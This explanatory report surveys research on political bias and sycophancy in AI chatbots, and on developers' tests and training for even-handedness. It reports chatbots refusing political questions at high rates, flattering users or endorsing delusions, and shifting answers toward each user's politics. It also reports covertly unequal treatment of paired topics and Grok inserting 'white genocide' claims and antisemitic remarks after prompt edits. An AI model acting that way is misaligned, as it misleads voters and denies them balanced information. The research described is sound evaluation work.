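Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 long conversations about conspiracy theories and delusions, some in the ChatGPT app and some through the API. The older ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers cannot apply a single correction to API results. The same API model also reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart.

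Systems can also rank differently in their apps than through their APIs. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares seven systems on general tests and finds a correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Neither study is about elections, but both give reason to doubt that the chatbot with the least slanted API answers is also the least slanted in the app voters use.

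### The mixed findings on Grok

Elon Musk's xAI presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. But Westwood's readers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning in 2025, and in The Washington Post's later test Grok leaned left more often than not. In Convovo's results, by contrast, Grok leaned firmly right, as did most of Grok 4.3's neutrality failures in *NewsBench*. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

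These findings do not necessarily conflict, because they cover several versions of Grok and different tasks. A model could take left-leaning positions on policy and still pick Republican candidates if it relied on conservative sources to choose between them. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and pages from X, Musk's social network, in 41%.

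Grok has also written an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which xAI offers as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to judge both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were especially favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia's to social liberals. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference in Grok's ratings was small.

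### The language of the question

A chatbot's answer can also change with the language of the question. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. In each language, a model wrote passages for a position, against it, and neutral. A program then placed the neutral passages on a line between the two sides. If a model's neutral passages on immigration sit near the middle in Greek but close to the "for" side in Spanish, what the model presents as neutral depends on the language.

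Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the political lean of the neutral passages, and the choice of model for 12%. So a voter may change the answer less by switching from Claude to Gemini than by switching from English to Spanish. The shifts between languages differed by topic, so no language was consistently more conservative.

The wording of a request mattered far more than its topic or language. Differences between requests on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation, and systematic differences made up the other 12%. Some of the apparent language effect may also come from wording, since Amayuelas and colleagues translated their prompts only once and a different translation might have given different results.

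### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy probably begins in post-training. The people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with users as well as help them.

A chatbot can be neutral on average and still give every user a slanted answer. Timoneda's scale for answers about abortion runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Suppose a chatbot gives liberal users answers at 8 and conservative users answers at 2. With equal numbers of each, its average is (8 + 2) / 2 = 5, the midpoint of the scale, though no user received a middle answer. A chatbot that gives everyone a balanced answer also averages 5. So does one that refuses to answer anyone, because testers usually score a refusal at the midpoint.

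To tell such chatbots apart, Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems and randomly assigned each scripted user a political identity. The user revealed it in small talk, asked a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four of the systems behaved quite differently:

| System | With liberal users | With conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Moved toward their view | Moved toward their view |
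| Grok 4.3 | Gave centrist answers | Moved toward their view |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Almost always declined to take a position | Took a position with 35% of strong conservatives, without adopting their view |
| Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download | Declined | Declined |

Grok's predecessor, Grok 3, had moved toward liberals as well as conservatives. The change from Grok 3 hardly affected Grok's average position, so a single bias score would not have shown it. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer.

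Timoneda reached the commercial models through their APIs, and few real users demand a direct answer three times, so the chatbot apps may show less sycophancy. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, but some would not take sides on abortion, which shows that developers can limit sycophancy where they choose to.

A chatbot can give a sycophantic answer even when the user hasn't stated an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes agreement with a user's stated opinion from agreement with the opinion a model predicts from the user's identity. For example, a chatbot that has stored a user's job at an oil refinery could agree with the views it predicts refinery workers hold. Earlier research summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that models often agree more with a user when they have a longer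 conversation history or a memory profile of that user.

Giving a chatbot more information about a user can also make it less agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented profiles covering users' age, work and personality. The models generally became more emotionally supportive. They also challenged users' assumptions more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to users' positions in debates. A voter who asks for help choosing a candidate might therefore get more pushback than one who argues with the chatbot, but the study did not test voting advice and its profiles did not include party affiliation.

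### ChatGPT in voters' own accounts

Those experiments all used invented users. The memory audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project used the accounts of 160 real users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each person's account. Some were about the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

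The extension sent each question twice under each memory setting, because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. If one answer with memory leans further right than one without, memory may be the cause, or the two answers may differ by chance. Two answers under the same setting show how large the chance differences are. Suppose such pairs typically differ by 0.5 points on the slant scale, and pairs with different settings by 0.6. Memory then accounts for the extra 0.1:

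memory effect = average gap between settings − average gap within a setting

The two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, saw the four answers together in random order and weren't told which ones had used memory. This largely addresses the concern that the judges themselves lean left, because a lean that affects all four ratings equally doesn't change the differences between them. The judges may still have guessed that an answer used memory when it mentioned something personal.

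The extra gap of 0.12 standard deviations reported earlier covers movement in either direction. The audit also measured movement toward the user's own party and found 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. Memory would produce the same average if it moved only one answer in twelve by a single point, which hardly any user would notice.

Some answers shifted far more than the average, including two that the project picked as illustrations. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3, the Democratic extreme, with it on. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, so the shift toward the user's side made the answer more neutral.

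ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance about one time in four if memory made no difference. Convovo's figure was 97%, but it used the API and also forbade the model to hedge, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap. In the Princeton audit, the slant seems to have come from what answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, though answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage the project published on 9 November.

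The analysis is preliminary, and the numbers may change. Of the two main results, the shift toward the user's own party is less certain. It met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the overall memory effect met a much stricter threshold of 0.1%. The participants all used ChatGPT and were willing to install a research extension. The audit measures only what memory adds, so it may miss personalisation based on a user's name or location.

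Switching a chatbot's whole memory on and off cannot reveal which remembered fact changed an answer. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment that would help, in which only the political party in the chatbot's memory changes while the question and the available search results stay the same.

Nobody has yet measured how a tilt this small affects a voter over months of use. Such a study would need a comparison group whose chatbot has no memory, as a trial of relationship advice illustrates. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. Their views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised.

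## How do developers train a chatbot to be even-handed?

A developer who wants to reduce a chatbot's slant can write instructions into the system prompt, train the model to match a description of a character, or reward it for balanced answers during post-training. The developer then runs automated tests on the model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published their rules for political answers and a test of how well their models follow them. An outside research group has published a training method that any developer could copy.

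### Rules and instructions

A company first has to decide what a good political answer looks like. Anthropic explains in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually give it in terms that people who hold the view would recognise and support.

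Anthropic puts these instructions in the system prompt of its own app, and reports that they make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. Not every user's chatbot gets them, because a business that builds a product on Claude can write a different system prompt and give the chatbot a political outlook, within Anthropic's usage policy.

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The early 2025 version included the principle that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. Its models should now approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user or developer who wants a particular perspective must ask for it explicitly, because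 the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in substance.

The rule against guessing what people want to hear is meant to prevent sycophancy. But under the revision, the model should also use memories and past conversations to understand what people want. In practice, this is hard to separate from guessing what they want to hear, because choosing what to emphasise for a particular user is one way of favouring a side. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

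### Training a character

Character training is a form of post-training, so it changes the model itself. Anthropic writes short first-person descriptions of traits, such as wanting to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". It then uses reinforcement learning to give the model higher rewards for answers closer to the description. Anthropic has trained models on political traits like this since early 2024.

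The traits can conflict with the rules. One trait commits Claude not to produce rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views", but if a user asks for the best case for gun rights, the answer may well change minds. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits. Someone has to compare the model's answers to find out whether it resolves such conflicts the same way for both sides.

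### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. In the first published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses to every pair on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, which a model would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The other two are how often a model hedges by acknowledging opposing views and how often it refuses.

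In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and almost zero for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Claude's even-handedness scores have changed little since then. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

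The top four models scored too close together to rank, and GPT-5's lower score may partly be due to the test setup. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it had found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

### OpenAI's loaded questions

OpenAI instead varies the slant of the question. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal version mentions "racist border militarization".

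GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most biased. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

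OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, it could be as high as 1%. OpenAI left web search out of the test, although the choice of sources can bias an answer.

### Covert political bias

Some slants are hard to see until two answers are side by side, because each answer might seem reasonable on its own. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows GPT-5.5's responses to the same hostile request about Christianity and about Islam. It listed ten kinds of harm for Christianity, but for Islam it declined to write a blanket attack, gave a shorter critique of particular laws and movements, and stressed that Muslims are diverse.

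Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, call this *covert political bias*. They list 38 techniques that can produce it. For example, a chatbot might write that one side's experts "noted" something while the other side's "claimed" it, or add caveats only to the inconvenient facts. Word order can also produce bias. "The speech was well received, but it contained controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same two facts in reverse order.

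Their test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model must describe each topic as good, bad, right and wrong, and each request is worded five ways, which gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of answers. One AI judge checks the two answers in a pair together for unequal treatment, which produces a *sentiment consistency* score. Another rates separately how well each answer does what the user asked, which produces a *helpfulness consistency* score.

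One score would not be enough, because a model can treat both sides alike by hedging every answer. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, came close to this, with the highest sentiment consistency of any existing model in the study (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness consistency (24.4%). A model can also be very helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side the user names. Phan and colleagues expect the sentiment score to detect this, though two equally manipulative answers might still score well.

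### Why the training multiplies two scores

Phan and colleagues propose Political Consistency Training, which turns such judgments into rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.

Half the training prompts ask for one side's case, in the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is". A judge rates these answers only on helpfulness, with rewards from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct, thoughtful answer.

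The other half simply ask "Tell me about X", so the answer should not take a side. To give the judge a scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes two reference answers on each topic, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist, both trying to appear neutral. The judge then places the model's answer between them. An answer in the middle earns 4 balance points, one that leans slightly earns 2, and one at either end earns 1. The same judge gives 0 helpfulness points to a broken answer, 1 to an answer that sits on the fence, and 3 to one with real substance. The reward is the product of the two:

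reward = balance points × helpfulness points

| | Broken (0) | Fence-sitting (1) | Substantive (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slight lean (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong lean (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the prompt is "Tell me about gun control". The answer "Gun control is a complex issue on which many people disagree" is perfectly balanced but gives almost no information, so it scores 4 × 1 = 4. An equally balanced answer that explains the main laws, the evidence and each side's reasons scores 4 × 3 = 12. A substantive answer that leans slightly to one side scores 6, still more than the first answer.

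If the training added the scores instead of multiplying them, the empty answer would get 5 and the good one 7, a much smaller difference. A broken answer that favoured nobody gets 0 under multiplication, but under addition it would get 4 (4 + 0), as much as a substantive answer with a strong lean (1 + 3).

### What the training changed

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the trained model scored higher than every leading model on both measures:

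| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

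Training on about 1,000 prompts produced a large improvement, but a score of 61.5% still means a good deal of bias remains. A model with slight bias in every pair would score 50%.

The trained model also had an advantage over the others, because its training shared a list of 38 techniques and one question wording with the test. Anthropic's paired requests are a fairer comparison, since Phan and colleagues did not train on them. On those requests, training raised the model's even-handedness from 82% to 98%. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% or 91%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%.

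The training reduced the model's left lean but did not remove it. When Phan and colleagues made the model choose between US policy proposals, it scored −8.1 before training and −5.0 after, on a scale where a simulated Bernie Sanders scored −11.4 and a simulated Donald Trump 9.7. A model can therefore become much more consistent in how it writes about the two sides and still lean left when forced to choose.

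They also tested whether Anthropic's system prompt could have the same effect without training. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

Whether the lower helpfulness is a real loss depends on what the user wanted. Claude's helpfulness score was 89.6% when the prompt began "Argue that", but only 38.9% for "Tell me how good X is" and "Tell me how bad X is". The judge gives lower scores to answers that add the other side's case. But someone who asks how bad gun control is may want to know whether it is bad at all, and Anthropic's rules favour balanced information on political questions. So some of what Phan and colleagues count as unhelpful may be what Anthropic intended. Their judge also gives higher scores to answers that are convincing or appeal to emotion,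 which fits poorly with Anthropic's trait about political rhetoric.

### The judges' own leanings

All these tests rely on AI judges, and a judge that leans left might rate a left-leaning answer as balanced. Anthropic replies that different judges mostly agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders on a similar task. That shows the grading is consistent, but two models trained on much the same text could share a political lean and make the same mistakes.

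AI judges can grade the same pair of answers differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. Amayuelas and colleagues, who also applied Anthropic's procedure in their study of languages, had three AI judges grade the same pairs. The share graded as even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, depending on the judge, so scores from different judges are not comparable. The judges agreed, however, on which topics scored worst.

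Phan and colleagues tried four judges, and all four ranked the trained model first. Its sentiment consistency was 61.5% with GPT-5.5 as the judge but 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Among the six leading models compared, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each had the best average when acting as the judge. Both margins were small, and Claude came last with Claude as the judge, so this is weak evidence that judges favour their own answers.

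Bias could also enter through the reference answers. If Gemini wrote a mild left-wing answer and a strident right-wing one, the midpoint would lean right, and the chatbot would learn to treat a right-leaning answer as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked for this with another AI judge and found 97.6% of Gemini's pairs usable but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, mostly because GPT-5.5's left-wing and right-wing answers were too similar. They have not yet tried reference answers written by people. Ratings from readers on both sides, like those Stray and colleagues collected, would be a more independent check on the whole method.

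### Pairs that are not true mirrors

A paired test treats any difference between two answers as a sign of bias, which makes sense only if the topics are counterparts. Some of the 50 pairs don't meet this condition. For example, Phan and colleagues pair "systemic racism", as the left-wing topic, with "rugged individualism", as the right-wing one. Many conservatives praise rugged individualism, but progressives who talk about systemic racism are condemning it, so "Argue that systemic racism is good" is not a left-wing request.

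Even well-matched requests can differ in the evidence behind them. Amayuelas and colleagues' main judge rated 14.5% of pairs uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. In those pairs, the model gave more help to the "for" side 11.5 times as often as to the "against" side, and answers on the "against" side generally contained more hedging. On climate change, "for" meant supporting environmental policies. Extra caveats in the case against those policies could be bias or corrections the evidence requires, and the grading does not distinguish between the two.

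The developers have partial answers to this. Anthropic treats factual accuracy as a separate requirement. Phan and colleagues argue that a strong stance is not necessarily biased, and they include false balance among the 38 techniques, so their judge can mark down an answer that presents a fringe claim as equal to a consensus. But the judge must also look for any asymmetry between the answers, and neither test checks an answer's claims against sources.

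### Other countries and longer conversations

The tests mostly compare two sides of American politics. Anthropic concentrated on US politics, OpenAI began with US English, and Phan and colleagues chose topics from American and Western debates. A country with six main parties has 15 pairs to compare on every issue and no single midpoint. OpenAI reports early signs that the five kinds of bias it measures are consistent across regions. Phan and colleagues expect their method to work in multi-party systems if developers choose local topics, but they have not tested this. Amayuelas and colleagues recommend reporting results for each language and topic because they found shifts between languages.

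Both paired tests also grade only one answer to one prompt, as Anthropic and Phan and colleagues acknowledge. The tests would therefore miss the sycophancy that Timoneda found in longer conversations. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting their training to reduce sycophancy by replacing the left-wing and right-wing reference answers with one that flatters the user and one that contradicts the user. An answer midway between the two would then earn the highest reward.

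## Is there a case for openly partisan chatbots?

The methods that make a chatbot even-handed can also make it one-sided. Some companies, politicians and researchers have deliberately built chatbots that favour one side, and several are open about it. Defenders compare these chatbots to party newspapers. Critics fear that each side will end up with its own version of events.

### How to make a chatbot partisan

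The easiest way to make a chatbot partisan is to instruct it to be. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to create a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker for two experiments in the United States. Each bot had a system prompt with instructions to reflect its side's principles, and a filter that limited its web searches to that side's news outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot. The searches cost about 48 cents per participant.

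An operator can change a chatbot's instructions overnight. In July 2025, xAI told Grok in its system prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can alter a chatbot quickly, without a full update. When The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok the same political questions, more than half of the answers moved to the right. Brookings thinks further training is a more likely cause of this shift than the prompt edit.

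A slant that comes from further training remains without an instruction. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, describe early work in which GPT-2, trained on tweets by liberals and conservatives, reflected partisan views more accurately than several other methods. Rozado, whose quizzes placed most chatbots left of centre, also made two partisan models as an experiment. He trained one on writing from magazines such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and the other on writing from National Review and The American Conservative. His quizzes placed each model on the intended side.

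The conservative social media company Gab offers an openly partisan chatbot called Arya. It was the most conservative of seven chatbots that Brookings tested with two political quizzes. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. But Arya was erratic, so although its users can be fairly sure which side it will take, they can't be sure how far it will go. When Brookings asked each question three times, Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the answer options into phrases like "agreeStrongly".

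Restricting the sources seems to do less on its own. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. In Brookings' test it cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet its quiz answers placed it left of centre. Many of the citations had little to do with the question. Asked about public funding of broadcasters, for example, it cited one article on the subject and others about education, the January 6th Committee and the Chinese Communist Party. The underlying model apparently answered much as it would have without the restriction.

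### Party and candidate chatbots

Parties and politicians have made chatbots too. In 2022, Denmark's Synthetic Party had a chatbot named Leader Lars as its head. The party had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed to stand for election. Fortune (2022) reports that when users asked whether Denmark should support Russia or Ukraine, Lars answered that the party "believes that we should support both". Even a party's own chatbot, then, may not give voters a clear position.

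The British Labour MP Mark Sewards has an AI version of himself that answers spoken questions in an imitation of his Yorkshire accent. According to PoliticsHome, it can describe some of his views and explain Labour's official positions on a limited set of topics. It also sends recordings of the conversations to his office. Sewards compares it to a more useful voicemail service.

US campaigns used similar bots on a larger scale before the 2026 midterms. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that companies train to sound like a candidate. These bots exchange personalised text messages with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants, which the campaigns use to shape later messages. Campaigns mostly hoped to hear from more voters but sometimes tried to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

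The best-documented general-purpose partisan chatbots, Arya and Truth Search, are both American and conservative. Their makers present them as a corrective to liberal bias in mainstream chatbots. Progressives may have felt less need for a chatbot of their own, since most mainstream ones already lean somewhat left.

### Grok and "white genocide"

Anyone who opens Arya can find out what kind of company made it. But when steering is undisclosed, the operator gives political instructions to a chatbot that people are using for other purposes.

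In May 2025, Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. When an X user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the supposed genocide (AFP, *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*, 2025). Other users got the same claims in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). The South African government says there is no evidence that white people are being persecuted (Kachwala, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, 2025).

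xAI blamed an employee. On 14 May, it said, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of company policy. xAI did not publicly name the person. It had blamed its staff before, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). In February, X users had discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, as PolitiFact recounts.

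xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Two months later Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that included the words "You tell it like it is". The programmer Simon Willison could not find that sentence in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the published copy by hand, so the public could not be sure it matched the prompt Grok was using.

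Grok was easy to catch because it raised South Africa in conversations about television and baseball. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to notice. Velez and colleagues are less worried about subtle instructions like this. They argue that a company has to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

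### The case for partisan chatbots

If no chatbot can be fully neutral, as Fisher and colleagues argue, then disclosing a chatbot's bias is more honest than calling it neutral. A reader of a socialist newspaper knows to look elsewhere for the case for tax cuts. Someone who asks a supposedly neutral chatbot about tax cuts has no such warning and may mistake a slightly biased answer for plain fact.

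Democracies have also had a partisan press for centuries. Newspapers endorse candidates, and parties print leaflets that readers don't expect to be fair. The usual safeguard is competition among these sources, and a defender of partisan chatbots can ask why software that explains politics should meet a stricter standard than a newspaper.

An advocate may also explain a position better than a summariser. In *On Liberty*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. Stray and colleagues cite Mill to support answers that include both sides, but this passage supports using an advocate at least as strongly as it supports having one impartial author write a short paragraph for each side.

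The argument about power is perhaps the hardest to answer. Hundreds of millions of people use a few companies' chatbots, so whoever defines "neutral" for those companies has great influence over which opinions are considered reasonable. A US executive order of July 2025 aims to limit federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality", and Brookings points out that it counts concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias among the ideological biases. People who like that definition might object to one written by the other party. If people could choose among several openly partisan chatbots, no single definition would apply to everyone.

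Stray and colleagues want neutral chatbots, but they grant that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy. They note that a mediator with close ties to one side can sometimes help settle a conflict, and suggest that both sides might still trust an AI openly aligned with one of them.

### The case against

The comparison with newspapers has a weakness. A party newspaper prints the same text for everyone, so its opponents can read it and reply. Timoneda points out that AI assistants send a different message to each user. If a partisan chatbot told one voter something false about a candidate just before an election, the candidate would probably never hear of it.

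A label can also mislead. A user who saw Truth Search's conservative sources and discounted its answers accordingly would, on Brookings' quiz results, have corrected in the wrong direction. And Mill was thinking of people who hold the view they defend, whereas GPT-5.1 will play a conservative or a progressive according to its prompt. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) raises the concern that a model with a political lean may caricature the side it is told to represent. (One-sided chatbots are not necessarily divisive. That experiment and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) use chatbots with a partisan identity to reduce hostility between the parties.)

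The larger worry is that each side will have its own source. Brookings warns that rival chatbots will further divide an already split information environment. Two neighbours who disagree about a new immigration law could each ask their own side's chatbot, get a fluent answer with citations, and come away with no common facts to argue from. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also answer a user's doubts as they arise.

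Flattery could make this worse, since a company that sells a chatbot to conservatives has a commercial reason not to contradict them. But general assistants flatter too. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a paper on Brazilian politics, describes the result as personalised echo chambers, and in Timoneda's experiments some leading models moved toward whatever view the user had revealed. Keeping partisan chatbots off the market would therefore not guarantee a common source of information. A chatbot with a fixed ideology might disagree with its users more often than a sycophantic one, for instance when a Republican asks a conservative chatbot to support a tax rise.

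Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. But they ask only that some widely used chatbots be broadly trusted, not that every chatbot be neutral. They found that balance reduces approval only slightly on average, which gives some hope that people would use these chatbots. Partisan chatbots could exist alongside them, as newspapers exist alongside encyclopedias. The remaining disagreement is about whether people discount a known bias, and whether they would keep using the shared source once they had one that agreed with them.

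### Do people discount a bias they know about?

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 people in the United States. Each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 and instructed not to deceive, then tried over three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view.

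Before the conversation, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw a blank screen, and another read a general note that AI can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their own party. The last group read a similar warning with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and they saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photo of him with Trump.

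Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 after the lighter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which was about Altman. The stronger warning made the drop 28% smaller than it was with no warning, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Complete reversals also became rarer. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% gave it up without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger one.

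The warned participants wrote more and argued more rather than simply tuning out. The warnings worked on both Democrats and Republicans, with no reliable difference between the two groups.

These percentages may understate how much the warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect. Everyone in the study talked to ChatGPT, and some people who pick a mistaken answer once will pick a different one later without any persuasion. If such changes account for part of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's own effect was smaller, and the warning removed a larger share of it.

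This result only partly supports the case for partisan chatbots. People can allow for a bias, as the argument requires, but nearly three quarters of the effect remained. A known bias also gives people a reason to doubt everything a source tells them, including what is true. ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus here, and people who trusted it less ended up further from that consensus.

The experiment also tested a warning about ChatGPT, not an openly Republican chatbot. An open declaration of partisanship might lead people to discount a chatbot's answers more than a note about training data does. But everyone who saw a partisan warning read that the chatbot leaned *against* them. Republicans are the more likely users of a Republican chatbot, and they have much less reason to be on guard.

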